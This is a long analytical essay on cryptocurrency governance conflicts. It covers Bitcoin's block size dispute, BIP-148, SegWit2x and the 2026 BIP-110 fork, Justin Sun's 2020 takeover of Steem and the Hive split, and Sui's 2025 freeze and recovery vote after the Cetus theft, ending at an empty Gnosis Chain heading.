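From 2015 to 2017, Bitcoin's developers, miners, companies and users fought over how many transactions a block should be allowed to hold. It was Bitcoin's longest internal conflict, and it involved no theft or software fault.

Nakamoto had limited blocks to one megabyte in 2010, apparently to stop anyone from flooding the network with junk. A typical transaction took up about 500 bytes, so a full block held around 2,000 of them. With a block every ten minutes, Bitcoin could process three or four payments a second worldwide. By 2015 blocks were filling up, and users increasingly had to outbid one another on fees.

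### What each side wanted Bitcoin to be

Large-block supporters wanted Bitcoin to be everyday money, with fees low enough that people could use it to buy a coffee. Nakamoto had called it an "electronic cash system" in the original paper and had written in 2010 that the block size limit could go up later. They argued that if the limit stayed the same, ordinary people would move to other coins and Bitcoin would serve only those who make large transfers. Fees did become too high for small purchases, averaging more than $50 per transaction at the peak in December 2017.

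Small-block supporters cared most about keeping nodes cheap to run, so that users could check that transactions followed the rules instead of trusting a company to do it. Full one-megabyte blocks add about 53 gigabytes to the chain each year, while full eight-megabyte blocks would add about 420. Small-block supporters expected small payments to move to systems built on top of Bitcoin, such as the Lightning network, which settles many payments with a few transactions on the chain. Many also thought a contested hard fork was dangerous whatever the block size.

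Each camp could accuse the other of changing Bitcoin. Raising the block size limit meant changing a rule, but leaving it in place also affected which uses of the network people could afford.

In August 2015 Andresen and another developer, Mike Hearn, released Bitcoin XT, a version that would raise the limit to eight megabytes if 75% of recent blocks signalled support. Eight businesses endorsed it, but it never came near the threshold. That December the developers of Bitcoin Core, the software most nodes run, proposed Segregated Witness, or SegWit. It moves signatures into a separate part of the block that older nodes never download. The part they do download stays under one megabyte, so the upgrade is a soft fork, although it roughly doubles the number of payments a block can hold. It also fixed a flaw that hindered Lightning.

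SegWit would take effect if miners signalled support in 95% of the blocks in a 2,016-block period, about two weeks, so any group with a little over 5% of the computing power could block it. Miners could signal from 15 November 2016, but LearnBitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)* puts support at only about 30% of blocks in May and early June 2017. Some miners were withholding support to get larger blocks. Gregory Maxwell, a Core developer, also alleged that SegWit would disable a hidden shortcut built into some mining machines. Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, denied using it on the live network.

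### Two plans to break the deadlock

The pseudonymous Shaolin Fry (2017) proposed a way to activate SegWit without waiting for the miners to agree, in *Mandatory activation of segwit deployment*. The proposal is usually called BIP-148, after its number in the series of Bitcoin Improvement Proposals. From 1 August 2017, nodes running BIP-148 would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. A chain of only signalling blocks would automatically pass the 95% threshold. All SegWit-ready nodes that followed this chain would then enforce the upgrade, including those without BIP-148. ForkLog, a news site, reported that more than 80% of the network already had SegWit-ready software.

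In *Simplify UASF Activation Logic, and update specification*, a discussion opened by da2ce7 (2017), Fry explained that the 1 August date left time for the upgrade even after a "ridiculous drop in hashrate", or computing power. SegWit's signalling period ran until 15 November, and the BIP-148 branch could still have completed the necessary blocks by then with 15% of the computing power.

Some of SegWit's strongest supporters disliked the plan. Maxwell (2017), in *I do not support the BIP 148 UASF*, urged patience and wrote that SegWit was "good enough to wait for". ("UASF" stands for "user-activated soft fork".)

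The companies' own plan was the New York Agreement, which the investment firm Digital Currency Group published on 23 May 2017. According to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'*, the signatories would activate SegWit with the support of 80% of the mining power and then raise the block size to two megabytes by a hard fork, a package that became known as SegWit2x. Its supporters claimed the backing of 58 companies in 22 countries, 83.28% of the mining power and 20.5 million wallets, according to Brave New Coin's *Segwit2x, ‘The New York Agreement’*, though the wallets belonged to customers whom the companies had not asked. LearnBitcoin's *New York Agreement (NYA)* notes that no Core developers signed.

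Fry had seen a copy of the agreement the day before it was published. Fry, writing as shaolinfry (2017), described it as a deal between "a select number of participants" and warned that its version of SegWit would be incompatible with the one already on people's computers. James Hilliard, an engineer at Bitmain Warranty, found a way to make the two versions compatible, which Bitcoin Magazine called "a bit hacky". Once 80% of the mining power signalled for the agreement, those miners would reject any block that did not also signal for the existing SegWit. All the remaining blocks would then carry that signal, which would meet the 95% threshold for activating the existing SegWit.

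Hilliard's method, BIP-91, therefore worked like BIP-148, except that miners with most of the computing power rejected the blocks. By June, more than 80% of miners were marking their blocks "NYA", as Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Miners Are Signaling Support for the New York Agreement* reported. BIP-91 took effect on 23 July, nine days before Fry's deadline, so BIP-148 nodes had no blocks left to reject. SegWit became active on 24 August.

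### How a minority could move the miners

Only around a tenth of reachable nodes were advertising support for BIP-148, and hardly any miners were. The supporters' threat was stronger than one would expect from these numbers, because a split would have exposed the two sides to different risks. As in 2010, ordinary nodes would have switched to the stricter branch if it had ever accumulated more work, and miners on the other branch would have lost all their income since the split. BIP-148 nodes would never have switched the other way, so their owners didn't face that risk, though their coins might have become worthless.

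A minority branch can catch up only if miners move to it, and miners go where the coins they earn sell for more. Each miner therefore had to judge whether buyers might prefer the BIP-148 coin. Most miners probably thought this unlikely, but they had little to lose by guarding against it.

Suppose ending up on the losing branch costs a miner a week's income, and updating the software to signal costs an hour's. A week has 168 hours, so signalling is the better choice if the chance of losing is above 1 in 168, or about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but they show why a weak threat can work when people can avoid it cheaply.

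People still dispute how much credit BIP-148 deserves for SegWit's activation. Some argue that its threat only hurried the miners in the New York Agreement, who had promised to activate SegWit anyway. But those miners could have activated it at any time since the previous November, and most had not. They also adopted a version compatible with existing nodes and finished just before 1 August, which is hard to explain without the BIP-148 deadline. BIP-148 almost certainly affected when and how they activated SegWit, but it is much less clear whether SegWit would have failed without it.

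### Bitcoin Cash and the end of SegWit2x

Some large-block supporters did not want SegWit and did not trust the promise of a later block size increase. Bitmain had announced in June that it would prepare a hard fork in case BIP-148 split the network. BIP-91 removed that danger, but others went ahead with a similar plan and created Bitcoin Cash on 1 August. It allowed eight-megabyte blocks and left out SegWit. Everyone who held bitcoin before the split received the same number of coins on the new chain.

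Bitcoin Cash's developers had prepared for it to be the minority chain. They changed the transaction format so that nobody could copy a payment from one chain to the other, as people could after Ethereum's split. They also let the mining difficulty fall quickly if few miners joined. Bitcoin Cash survived under its own name, at a small fraction of Bitcoin's price. Many committed large-block supporters moved to it and left the argument over Bitcoin itself.

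The hard fork promised in New York was due in mid-November. CryptoCoinsNews quotes the agreement as promising two "parallel upgrades" that would be "deployed simultaneously". In practice SegWit came first, and the larger blocks were to follow about three months later. By September the small-block camp, which had never signed the agreement, had everything it wanted from it and no reason to help with the larger blocks.

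The companies also needed much more cooperation this time. Most nodes could already enforce SegWit, which was a soft fork, but two-megabyte blocks needed a hard fork, and Core's developers would not provide the software. Brave New Coin observed that the agreement was a statement of intent that nobody had submitted for review, and that the 58 companies amounted to a small group of individuals. Several signatories withdrew during the autumn. Traders could already bet on both coins, and they priced the SegWit2x coin at well under a quarter of the existing one. Some exchanges said they would keep the name "bitcoin" for the old chain.

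On 8 November, about a week before the fork was due, six leaders of the project called it off, saying that they had not built enough consensus. Miners with most of the computing power were still signalling support for it. Signalling cost them nothing, but mining the new chain would have paid them in a coin that traders expected to be worth far less than the existing one.

### BIP-110: a temporary rule against data

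The method of 2017 was used again in 2026, in a dispute over what people may store in blocks. Since 2022, users had been putting images and other files into Bitcoin transactions. Node operators can decline to pass such transactions on, but they have to accept any that a miner includes in a block. In October 2025, Bitcoin Core relaxed its default 83-byte limit on one kind of data. Many opponents of the change moved to Bitcoin Knots, an alternative version maintained by Luke Dashjr, the developer who had seen how to resolve the 2013 split.

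Ohm (2025) developed a draft by Dashjr into BIP-110, *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork*. For one year, its rules would ban any continuous piece of data longer than 256 bytes, restore the 83-byte limit and disable several features that people used to hide data or that developers had reserved for later upgrades. Ohm calls it a "targeted intervention to mitigate a specific crisis". In form, it was a temporary override, although it applied to a whole class of transactions.

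Supporters of the limit argued that a person who stores a picture in a block pays one fee to one miner, while every node operator downloads, keeps and serves the picture and receives none of that money. Operators may object to some of the content. Supporters also thought that files were competing with payments for space and making Bitcoin more expensive to use as money. Ohm chose a limit of 256 bytes because compressed images can be as small as 300 to 400 bytes.

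Ohm concedes that the rules could not end the practice, because people could still cut a file into small pieces, but says the rules would make it more expensive and send "a clear message". Critics could reply that this is a small gain for a contested rule change. They also worried that developers who banned one unpopular use might later ban another. Ohm answers that the rules leave payments alone and would lapse unless users renewed them, but admits that a few unusual payment arrangements might freeze or lose coins. Coins that existed before activation would be exempt.

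The proposal needed signals from 1,109 of the 2,016 blocks in a period, or 55%, to take effect early. Ohm justified setting the threshold below the usual 95% by arguing that the change was urgent and the rules were temporary. If miners did not reach 55%, nodes running BIP-110 would reject blocks that did not signal support, starting at block 961,632. The software had no state for a failed proposal, so if miners refused, these nodes would keep waiting for blocks that complied.

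In *ReducedData Temporary Softfork (BIP-110/RDTS)*, a supporter asked Bitcoin Core to include the rules and hoped their activation would "heal the divide in our community". Core did not adopt them.

### A branch of two blocks

Only 51 of the 2,016 blocks before the deadline (2.53%) signalled support for BIP-110. On 8 August 2026, the nodes running it began to reject the other miners' blocks and split off. Their branch grew by two blocks and then stalled.

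With only 2.53% of the network's computing power, the branch would have needed roughly two years to return to normal ten-minute blocks. Bitcoin sets the difficulty of mining so that the whole network finds a block every ten minutes on average, and resets it only every 2,016 blocks. At the branch's share of the computing power, a block takes 10 ÷ 0.0253 ≈ 395 minutes, or 6.6 hours. Block 961,632 was the first of a new difficulty period, so the branch had to find all 2,016 blocks at this pace before the first reset, which would have taken about 18 months. A reset can lower the difficulty by at most a factor of four, so the next two periods would also have been slow, at about 4.6 months and five weeks.

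Even this assumes that everyone who had signalled would stay. The day after the split, Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, asked for the proposal to be marked as closed. In his thread on the developers' mailing list, Mark Erhardt, a developer known as Murch, reported that the main chain had grown by 134 blocks. A branch with 2.53% of the power would find three or four blocks on average in that time, so the two it had found were not unusual. But the miner who had produced the later one had since announced that they were stopping.

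In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr later estimated that the branch retained about 0.15% of the earlier computing power. At that rate, a block takes 4.6 days and the first difficulty reset is about 25 years away. By the end of August the branch had added only six more blocks, compared with the 80 or so it would have added with 2.5% of the power.

### Whose chain was Bitcoin?

Dashjr reverses the usual account and says the miners were the ones who forked. According to him, when BIP-110's signalling rule took effect, nearly all miners deliberately produced blocks that broke it. Those blocks were invalid, so by building on them the miners "attempted a hostile hard fork". He says the attempt failed because it lacked consensus, and that it produced a separate coin, which he calls "Spamcoin". In his view, Bitcoin itself was the branch that had nearly stopped. Greg Tonoski, replying to Atack, similarly argued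 that BIP-110 had activated. He cited an estimated 18,000 nodes and said he was still accepting payments with his own.

This is consistent if one starts from the rules in BIP-110's software, but anyone can write a stricter rule, install it and then say that everyone else has left. The miners had changed nothing on 8 August, and every node without BIP-110 kept accepting their blocks. Murch concluded in Atack's thread that "the Bitcoin network rejected the soft fork" and that the small branch was a new coin. His description better fits how people behaved, since nearly all of them kept using the larger chain as Bitcoin.

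If the figure of 18,000 nodes is accurate, the proposal had a real following. But one person can run many nodes cheaply, so the figure doesn't measure how many people took part. It also doesn't measure how much business passed through the nodes.

### The removal of an editor

Dashjr also lost his post over the dispute as one of the editors who maintain the collection of Bitcoin Improvement Proposals. *Motion to remove Luke Dashjr from BIP Editors* (Murch, 2026), posted on 9 August, argued that Dashjr had used the position in ways that raised concerns about conflicts of interest, done little of the editors' work, championed a contentious fork and lost the other editors' trust. The Defiant's *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled* reports that he lost his access about 26 hours later. He called the accusations false, and announced a sabbatical from the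 mining pool Ocean minutes before an editor confirmed his removal.

There was no written procedure for removing an editor. Lopp (2026), in *Motion to remove Luke Dashjr from BIP Editors*, called the motion unprecedented for this reason, though he supported the change. Several people posted their approval under *Remove Luke from BIP Editors* (Murch, 2026) on the software site GitHub, and Murch, who had made the motion, wrote "Looks like the Ayes had it". The rules for closing a proposal were stricter, and Atack had to allow four weeks for objections before changing BIP-110's status.

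An editor who helps to lead a rival network has an obvious conflict of interest, so the decision is defensible. But it was made hastily and informally, which gave Dashjr's supporters a fair complaint about the process. The decision had little practical effect, because editors control a collection of documents and Dashjr remained free to publish software, which he promptly did.

### The restart

The stalled branch's supporters could not wait 25 years, so they decided on a hard fork. From block 961,640 they replaced Bitcoin's mining algorithm, SHA256d, with BLAKE2b, which existing Bitcoin mining machines cannot run. They also cut the difficulty about four-million-fold for the first block. Dashjr argued that without a new algorithm the branch would depend on miners who had already deserted it and who could return and overwhelm it at any time. Supporters of BIP-148 had thought of the same remedy.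 Less than two hours after shaolinfry (2017) asked, in *Mandatory activation of segwit deployment*, for that proposal to be published, a commenter mentioned a contingency plan for a new mining algorithm.

The first block under the new algorithm had to contain a *New York Post* headline from 30 August, to prove that nobody had mined it earlier. The fork also reduced the maximum block size. People who had set out to tighten Bitcoin's rules for one year were now running a network with a different mining algorithm and block size limit, and every participant had to install its software.

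Faridi (2026), in *BIP-110 Revival Push Brings Chain-Split And Replay Risks Back Into Focus*, warned in August that the planned restart lacked the protection against copied payments that Bitcoin Cash had included. The Korean reporter 채 (2026), in *비트코인 채굴 알고리즘 9월1일 BLAKE2b로 교체…BIP-110 실패 후 두번째 반란*, wrote that no exchange or wallet supported the restart as of 1 September. Dashjr has since begun to write up the restart's rules as formal proposals. The coin is useful as money mainly to people who have agreed among themselves to accept it.

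### Why the same method failed

| | BIP-148, 2017 | BIP-110, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks signalling beforehand | about 30% in May and early June, all from 23 July | 2.5% |
| Cost to miners of giving in | almost nothing | some fees from data, for a year |
| Exchanges and businesses | many wanted SegWit and had agreed to activate it | none supported the restart on 1 September |
| Nodes able to enforce the upgrade | over 80% | only those that had installed BIP-110 |
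| Bitcoin Core's developers | had written SegWit, but disagreed about BIP-148 | did not adopt the rules |

Fry wrote openly about hoping that miners would activate SegWit before the deadline. This was a reasonable bet because most of the industry already favoured the upgrade, and miners could give way without losing face by keeping a promise made in New York. But BIP-110's supporters needed miners to fear a split over rules that most of them did not want to adopt. The miners expected one another to refuse, and in a coordination game that expectation was enough to make refusal safe.

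The earlier calculation gives a very different result for 2026. Suppose BIP-110 would have cost a miner 1% of a year's income in lost fees, or about 3.7 days' worth. If being on the losing branch costs a week's income, as before, giving in makes sense only when the BIP-110 branch has a better than 52% chance of winning. With 2.5% of blocks signalling, no miner had reason to think the branch's chances were close to that.

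### Who decides in Bitcoin

The events of 2017 only partly support the lesson many people took from them, that users running nodes are in charge and miners follow. The companies and miners behind SegWit2x had over 80% of the computing power and still could not raise the block size limit, because they would have been making coins that other people's software rejected and that buyers did not want. But the threat in BIP-148 succeeded without anyone carrying it out, and most of the people involved agreed about SegWit, so it could not show what would happen if miners refused.

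The fork of 2026 showed that a node has influence when its owner accepts coins that others want to spend or sell. If a large exchange's node rejects a block, the miner cannot sell the reward there, but the miner loses almost nothing if thousands of nodes whose owners receive few payments reject it. Counting nodes is therefore a poor way to measure support, and SegWit2x had already shown the same about counting miners' signals.

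No group in these disputes could impose a change alone. Core's developers wrote SegWit and then waited months, miners could stall it but could not force through larger blocks, and businesses could sign agreements but could not make their customers go along. Each group could block a change much more easily than make one. That difficulty protects holders from a hasty override, but it would equally hinder a useful one, such as a freeze of coins exposed to quantum computers, if any of these groups objected.

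A comparison with 2013 also suggests that miners care about who is left behind. That year, the large pools gave up income to rejoin users whom a fault had split off without their knowledge. In 2026, miners did not rejoin the nodes on the smaller branch, which had split off on purpose.

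## Steem 2020: a takeover with other people's votes

Bitcoin's disputes dragged on because no group could change the rules alone. Steem, a blockchain launched in 2016 to run social media sites, had seventeen elected people who could change its rules in minutes. Its main site, Steemit, worked much like the discussion site Reddit, except that users earned newly created coins, called STEEM, for writing popular posts.

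Steem's block producers, called witnesses, did the work that miners do on Bitcoin and also decided on rule changes. Coin holders elected them in a continuous vote weighted by stake. To vote, a holder had to stake coins, which meant locking them up and being able to withdraw them only in thirteen weekly instalments. Each user could vote for up to 30 candidates or give their votes to a proxy, as *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains. The top 20 candidates held seats, and a twenty-first seat rotated among the others. A rule change needed approval from 17 witnesses.

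The year before the takeover, *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) called Steem's decentralisation "quite fragile", having found that most of the leading producers and their biggest voters had financial dealings with one another. Li, Xu and Duan (2023), in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, calculated that before February 2020 a single voter could swing up to a fifth of the seats. About half of all coins were not staked, so whoever controlled those coins could change the result of an election.

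### The founding stake

The company behind the site, Steemit Inc., had mined a very large stake at launch, before most people knew the network was running. It had said it would spend these coins on development and not vote with them. On 14 February 2020, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, Steemit's chairman announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain Tron. The price was reportedly just under $8 million.

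Sun said the stake was 65 million STEEM. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, by Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, puts it at about 20% of the supply, while *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on blockchain organisations, says 30%. The lower figure fits the other data better. In March, exchanges staked 42 million coins for Sun's side, and the staked share of the supply rose by about 15 percentage points. If 65 million coins were 30% of the supply, 42 million would be 19%, more than the whole rise. Even 20% of the supply, if all of it was staked, would have carried about 40% of the votes, because so many other holders did not take part.

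### The freeze

The producers feared that Sun would use the stake to replace them and move Steem's coin to Tron. They prepared a soft fork in a private chat group, and a majority adopted it at 10 pm UTC on 23 February, the time given in *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020). The producers' joint *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* lists five Steemit accounts and twelve kinds of transaction that they would no longer process for those accounts. Sun could not vote with, sell, transfer or withdraw the coins.

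Unlike the miners in Ethereum's abandoned 2016 soft fork, Steem's producers could reject the banned transactions without running them first, because each Steem transaction lists its actions and the account it comes from.

The producers based their case on Steemit's promise to pay for development and stay out of elections. *Softfork 0.22.2 // The Steema Carta*, written by one of them, traces that promise through forum posts, videos, release notes and the company's 2017 plans. Users had put up with one company holding an "outrageously sized stake" on that condition. On this view, Sun took on the same obligation when he bought the coins.

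Sun replied that other people had frozen property he had bought. In tweets quoted in CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun*, he called the freeze an offence against the "sanctity of private property". Steem's software had never enforced the promise, and Sun's representative later told users that the contract of sale did not limit what he could do with the stake.

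Several users who commented under the producers' statement did not particularly like Sun but still objected. They asked who would invest in a coin that twenty people could take away. One pointed out that stopping the owner from voting with the stake was quite different from stopping the owner from selling it. Another noted that a "temporary" measure with no end date might last forever, and suggested a limit of three months. Some thought the producers were protecting their own paid positions and should resign.

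The producers' supporters had a reasonable argument for blocking withdrawals. Sun could have taken out 5 million coins a week, staked them again in new accounts and voted from there, and only a hard fork could have stopped a withdrawal once it had begun. That justified a short freeze with a fixed end, but the producers imposed an open-ended one without notice. They also told anyone who disagreed to vote them out, when they had just taken the vote away from the holder most likely to do so. Keeping the stake out of elections was a fair aim because it held Steemit to its word, but the producers abused their position in how far the freeze went and how they decided on it.

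### Forty-four minutes on 2 March

Sun responded with a friendly open letter that proposed a call on 6 March. He did not wait for it. Li and colleagues reconstructed what happened on 2 March from Steem's own blocks:

- In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked coins worth $7,469,573. They and six other accounts handed their votes to a single proxy.
- In the next 8 minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had had almost no support until then. All 20 won seats, and each of the old producers fell exactly 20 places.
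- In the last 9 minutes, the new producers lifted the freeze, and the founding stake began voting for them.

Most of the newly staked coins were deposits that exchanges held for customers, who had no say in the matter. The Block reports that Binance, Huobi and the Sun-linked exchange Poloniex staked over 42 million STEEM between them. Dan Hensley, one of Sun's leading opponents, discovered that Binance had used almost a million of his own coins to vote against his side.

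Sun had to persuade a few exchange executives, who stood to lose little if Steem's users were unhappy. He did not have to buy the coins, so Li and colleagues overstate Steem's resistance when they measure it by the $7.5 million, which they treat as voting power he had to accumulate. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, apologised and said he had approved the vote "thinking (wrongly) it was a regular upgrade/fork", according to Brave New Coin's *Steemit takes control as exchanges reject a hostile takeover*. A Huobi vice-president said that Sun had described an attack on the network without mentioning that the frozen coins were his. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reports that both exchanges denied taking bribes.

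Ethereum's coin vote of 2016 had ignored known exchange addresses for exactly this reason. Steem's elections counted every staked coin, whoever held the keys.

### How one voter could win every seat

On Steem, each coin could give one full vote to each of up to 30 candidates. Suppose one side has 51 coins and the other has 49, and each side puts up 20 candidates. Every candidate on the first side gets 51 votes and every candidate on the second gets 49, so the first side wins all 20 seats with 51% of the coins.

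Li and colleagues calculated how a lower limit on votes per coin would change this. An attacker needs 17 of the 20 elected seats to rewrite the rules, so defenders who all cooperate can block it by holding 4. If the defenders have *p* coins and each coin can cast 30 votes, they can give each of their candidates *p* votes, but the attacker can do the same for 17 candidates with *p* coins. If each coin can cast only 4 votes, the defenders can still give 4 candidates *p* votes each. The attacker then needs 17*p* votes to match that for 17 candidates, which takes 17*p*/4 = 4.25*p* coins.

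When defenders cooperate, lowering the limit below 4 votes per account makes a takeover no harder. Jeong (2020) similarly found in *Centralized Decentralization* that allowing fewer votes per account makes a takeover more expensive only up to a point, and that a strict limit of one vote may be unnecessary.

These calculations leave out a drawback of a lower limit. If an attacker needs 4.25 times the defenders' coins, any united group with about a fifth of the staked coins can block every rule change, including a useful repair.

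Real voters also did much worse than the defenders in the model. More than half of Steem's voters chose fewer than three candidates, and much of their support went to candidates ranked too low to win a seat. Sun's proxy used 20 votes and wasted none. Li, Xu and Duan report that a single voter dominated nearly the whole committee for months after the takeover. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that one voter on Tron had enough power to take over that network in October 2019.

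### From stalemate to exit

Zhao announced on 3 March that Binance had removed its votes, and Huobi soon followed. Sun had the founding stake again and no longer depended on the exchanges, so Brave New Coin's report that power was back with the community was premature. The exchanges could cancel their votes at once, but the thirteen-week rule kept their customers' coins locked up.

Steem's users cast or delegated votes nearly 40,000 times within a day, about a hundred times the usual rate. Many backed a short list of candidates from one widely read post. By 8 March they had won back ten of the twenty seats, which left neither side with the 17 approvals it needed to change anything. Both sides bought more coins, and on 16 March Sun received another 2.6 million STEEM and regained the upper hand.

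His opponents left and, at 14:00 UTC on 20 March, started a copy of Steem called Hive, with the same accounts, posts and balances. *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain* says that no coins would go to the accounts holding the founding stake or to those who had "actively contributed to (and publicly declared support for)" the centralisation of Steem. Hive's founders thus edited the ledger they copied, unlike the supporters of Ethereum Classic, who had kept an old ledger as it was.

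The copy was made to leave out the founding stake, but leaving out Sun's supporters as well is harder to defend. Readers of the announcement repeatedly asked for a list of the excluded accounts and complained that they got no answer. A producer from the Korean community said that users there had lost about 4 million coins for voting for at least two of Sun's candidates. Hive's defenders argued that Hive had taken nothing from these people, who still had their STEEM and were not owed new coins. They were right that no property was taken, but the exclusion still penalized people for how they had voted, in a network set up to protect its elections from abuse.

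### Who moved

In *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks through Network Structure* (2024), Ba, Dileo and colleagues followed accounts on both chains until January 2021. They analyzed social activity, such as posting and voting on posts, separately from money transfers.

| | Active only on Steem | Active on Hive | Share of active accounts on Hive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social activity | 43,339 | 21,454 | 33% |
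| Money transfers | 12,757 | 16,295 | 56% |

Most people who used Steem to write and read stayed, while most of those who transferred money switched to Hive. The figures somewhat overstate the departure, because a single action on Hive counted as leaving, even for someone who kept using Steem. They also count accounts rather than people, and one person can have several. Even so, investors also seem to have preferred Hive, since within weeks its coins were worth about three times as much in total as Steem's.

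Ba and colleagues also grouped accounts by whom they had dealt with before the split. Groups on the edge of the network were more likely to leave, and groups whose members traded heavily with one another tended to stay. The study suggests that people follow those they do business with. Language may also have played a part, since Korean users had formed their own community and Hive had shut some of them out.

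### The seizure

Many of Hive's founders still had coins on Steem. In April, Steem's new producers froze eight accounts holding about $3.2 million. On 20 May, they used a hard fork to take 23.6 million STEEM, worth about $6.3 million, from 64 accounts. The announcement, quoted by CoinDesk (2020), accused the owners of "criminal activities" and of contributing to a threat against Steem. The new producers' *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* invited users to propose accounts that should be exempt, so owners could appeal only after losing their coins.

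Sun said he had no part in the decision and had withdrawn his own candidates in April. Opponents replied that the founding stake was still keeping the new producers in office.

After the producers had transferred the coins, an unknown person moved them to the exchange Bittrex and asked it to return them to their owners. Bittrex declined on the grounds that Steem's consensus, "regardless of how it was reached", had assigned the coins to the producers' account, as CoinDesk's *Caught Up in Steem Squabble, Bittrex to Return Tokens Diverted* reports. Several owners sued Bittrex in June. The exchange's rule is simple to apply, but it gives anyone who captures a network a right to its users' property.

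The seizure was much worse than the February freeze. The freeze was tied to a specific promise, and the producers could reverse it without loss to Sun. In May the new producers took their opponents' savings as punishment. But the freeze had shown everyone that 17 producers could stop a named person from using their own coins, and the producers who imposed it had then lost that power in an election.

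### What leaving could and could not repair

Hive's founders could leave with nearly everything they valued because Steem's posts, contacts and balances were on a public ledger that anyone could copy without Sun's permission. They left the founding stake out of the new chain, so Sun could not use it to outvote them there. Ethereum could no longer split as easily, because the dollars backing some of its tokens cannot be copied with the ledger.

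The owners of the seized coins could not have withdrawn all their STEEM in time. Someone who began withdrawing on 20 March would have received eight of the thirteen instalments by 20 May, with 38% of their staked coins still locked when the seizure came. The lock-up was meant to make voters care about Steem's future, but it also kept their coins where people they had voted against could seize them.

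Hive's main safeguard was a 30-day wait before newly staked coins could be used to vote. On Steem, this would have prevented the 2 March takeover as it happened, because users would have had a month to notice the exchanges' deposits and complain. It does not stop a large holder who has already waited. Halaburda (2025), in *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms*, proposes disclosing who holds voting coins and capping each holder's votes. Disclosure would probably have helped exchange customers. A cap is easy to evade where one person can open many accounts, and Sun's side used nine on 2 March.

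A smaller founding stake might have mattered more than any of these rules. In December 2021, producers on EOSIO, a blockchain with almost the same voting system, stopped its founding company from transferring its early coins to another firm, and no takeover followed. Li and colleagues credit EOSIO's greater resistance, but the company had only about 6% of the coin supply.

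## Sui and Gnosis 2025: freeze first, vote afterwards

Steem's producers froze a large stake without asking coin holders what should happen to it. In 2025, two other networks, Sui and Gnosis Chain, responded to thefts in two steps. A small group first stopped the stolen coins from moving, and a larger group then decided whether to take them from the thief and return them.

The case for two steps is that a vote is too slow to stop a theft. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 interventions in detail. The median time to contain a loss was about 30 minutes when a few keyholders could act and 60 to 90 minutes when a council had to agree. Votes took days or weeks. Their model gives the expected cost of an emergency system as:

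*cost of having the power + the sum, over possible emergencies, of probability × (time to contain × loss per unit of time + disruption to others)*

The first term is the trust a network loses because somebody could intervene, even if nobody ever does. Elem and Talmon admit that designers cannot estimate it very confidently. The rest of the formula shows that a freeze helps because the loss stops growing once the thief can't move the coins, so a vote can take weeks without adding to it. On Ethereum in 2016, the child DAO's waiting period happened to give people time to decide.

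### Sui: the freeze

Sui is a blockchain whose coin holders delegate their stake to validators, who also vote on their behalf. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as a program on Sui. Validators soon began to ignore all transactions from the thief's two addresses, which froze the roughly $162 million still held there, but they could not freeze the rest.

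According to Blockworks, the validators coordinated outside the network, without a vote or a change to the protocol rules. The newsletter wublock, in *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?*, compares the thief's position to having a bank card that every cash machine refuses. A transaction on Sui needs the approval of validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power, so validators with just over a third could block the thief's transactions without the others joining in.

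Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, proposed code that would have gone further and let a prepared "recovery" transaction skip the signature check. It withdrew the code within hours after users protested.

The freeze alone angered many people. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro, quoted in Bitcoinist's *SUI’s $220 Million Crypto Hack Fuels Centralization Backlash*, said that every such network other than Ethereum was "just an enterprise blockchain". Defenders called the freeze an "emergency brake" for rare, large thefts. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, told Blockworks that neither it nor Mysten Labs could block addresses or control validators.

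### Sui: moving coins without the key

Cetus then asked for a vote on taking the coins. Sui Foundation's *Cetus Incident Response Onchain Community Vote* sets out the rules. Each validator could vote yes, no or abstain, weighted by the coins staked with it, and could not change its vote. The proposal would pass if more than half of the stake voted yes or no, and more of it voted yes than no. Just over a quarter of the stake could therefore have approved it, but 90.9% voted yes. Voting opened on 27 May and could have lasted seven days, but it closed on 29 May because the remaining stake could no longer change the result.

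The vote approved a software upgrade, and the coins could not move until validators ran it. Validators normally check that a payment carries a signature that only the holder's private key can produce. The upgrade made one exception for each of the thief's addresses. Each exception specified the thief's address, a second address that could sign in its place, and the digital fingerprint of the only transaction it covered. The coins could then be moved without the thief's key. In Ethereum's 2016 fork, by contrast, the new software changed the balances directly.

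The coins went to a wallet with six keys, and each payment required four of them. Cetus, the Foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor, held two keys each. Cetus was to propose payments to the victims, and OtterSec was to check that they matched the published plan. The Foundation was to sign only if another signer could not. Any two organisations had enough keys to make a payment, so Cetus and the Foundation could have bypassed the auditor.

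### Who voted on Sui

Only 114 validators could vote, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Questionable decentralization*. On the last day of voting, the journal counted 83.6% of the stake in favour, 0.3% against and 1.5% abstaining. The other 14.5% had not voted, and exchanges such as Coinbase and OKX held most of it. The yes share then rose by 7.3 percentage points before the close, so some exchanges probably voted with their customers' coins, as they had on Steem, though this time their votes did not change the result.

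Turnout in the Sui vote was far higher than the 5.5% in Ethereum's 2016 coin vote, but the two figures measure different things, because a Sui validator votes with all the coins delegated to it, including those of people who have never heard of the vote. Holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another, but they turned out to have only two days to notice the vote and switch.

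The Foundation left its own stake out of the count to stay neutral, though with so few votes against, the stake would hardly have affected the result. Elem and Talmon think leaving it out helped people to accept the result, and it did remove the most obvious objection. But the Foundation also ran the vote and held two of the six keys. It was also going to lend Cetus money to repay its customers, so it had a financial interest in Cetus recovering the $162 million.

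### Gnosis Chain: the freeze and the debate

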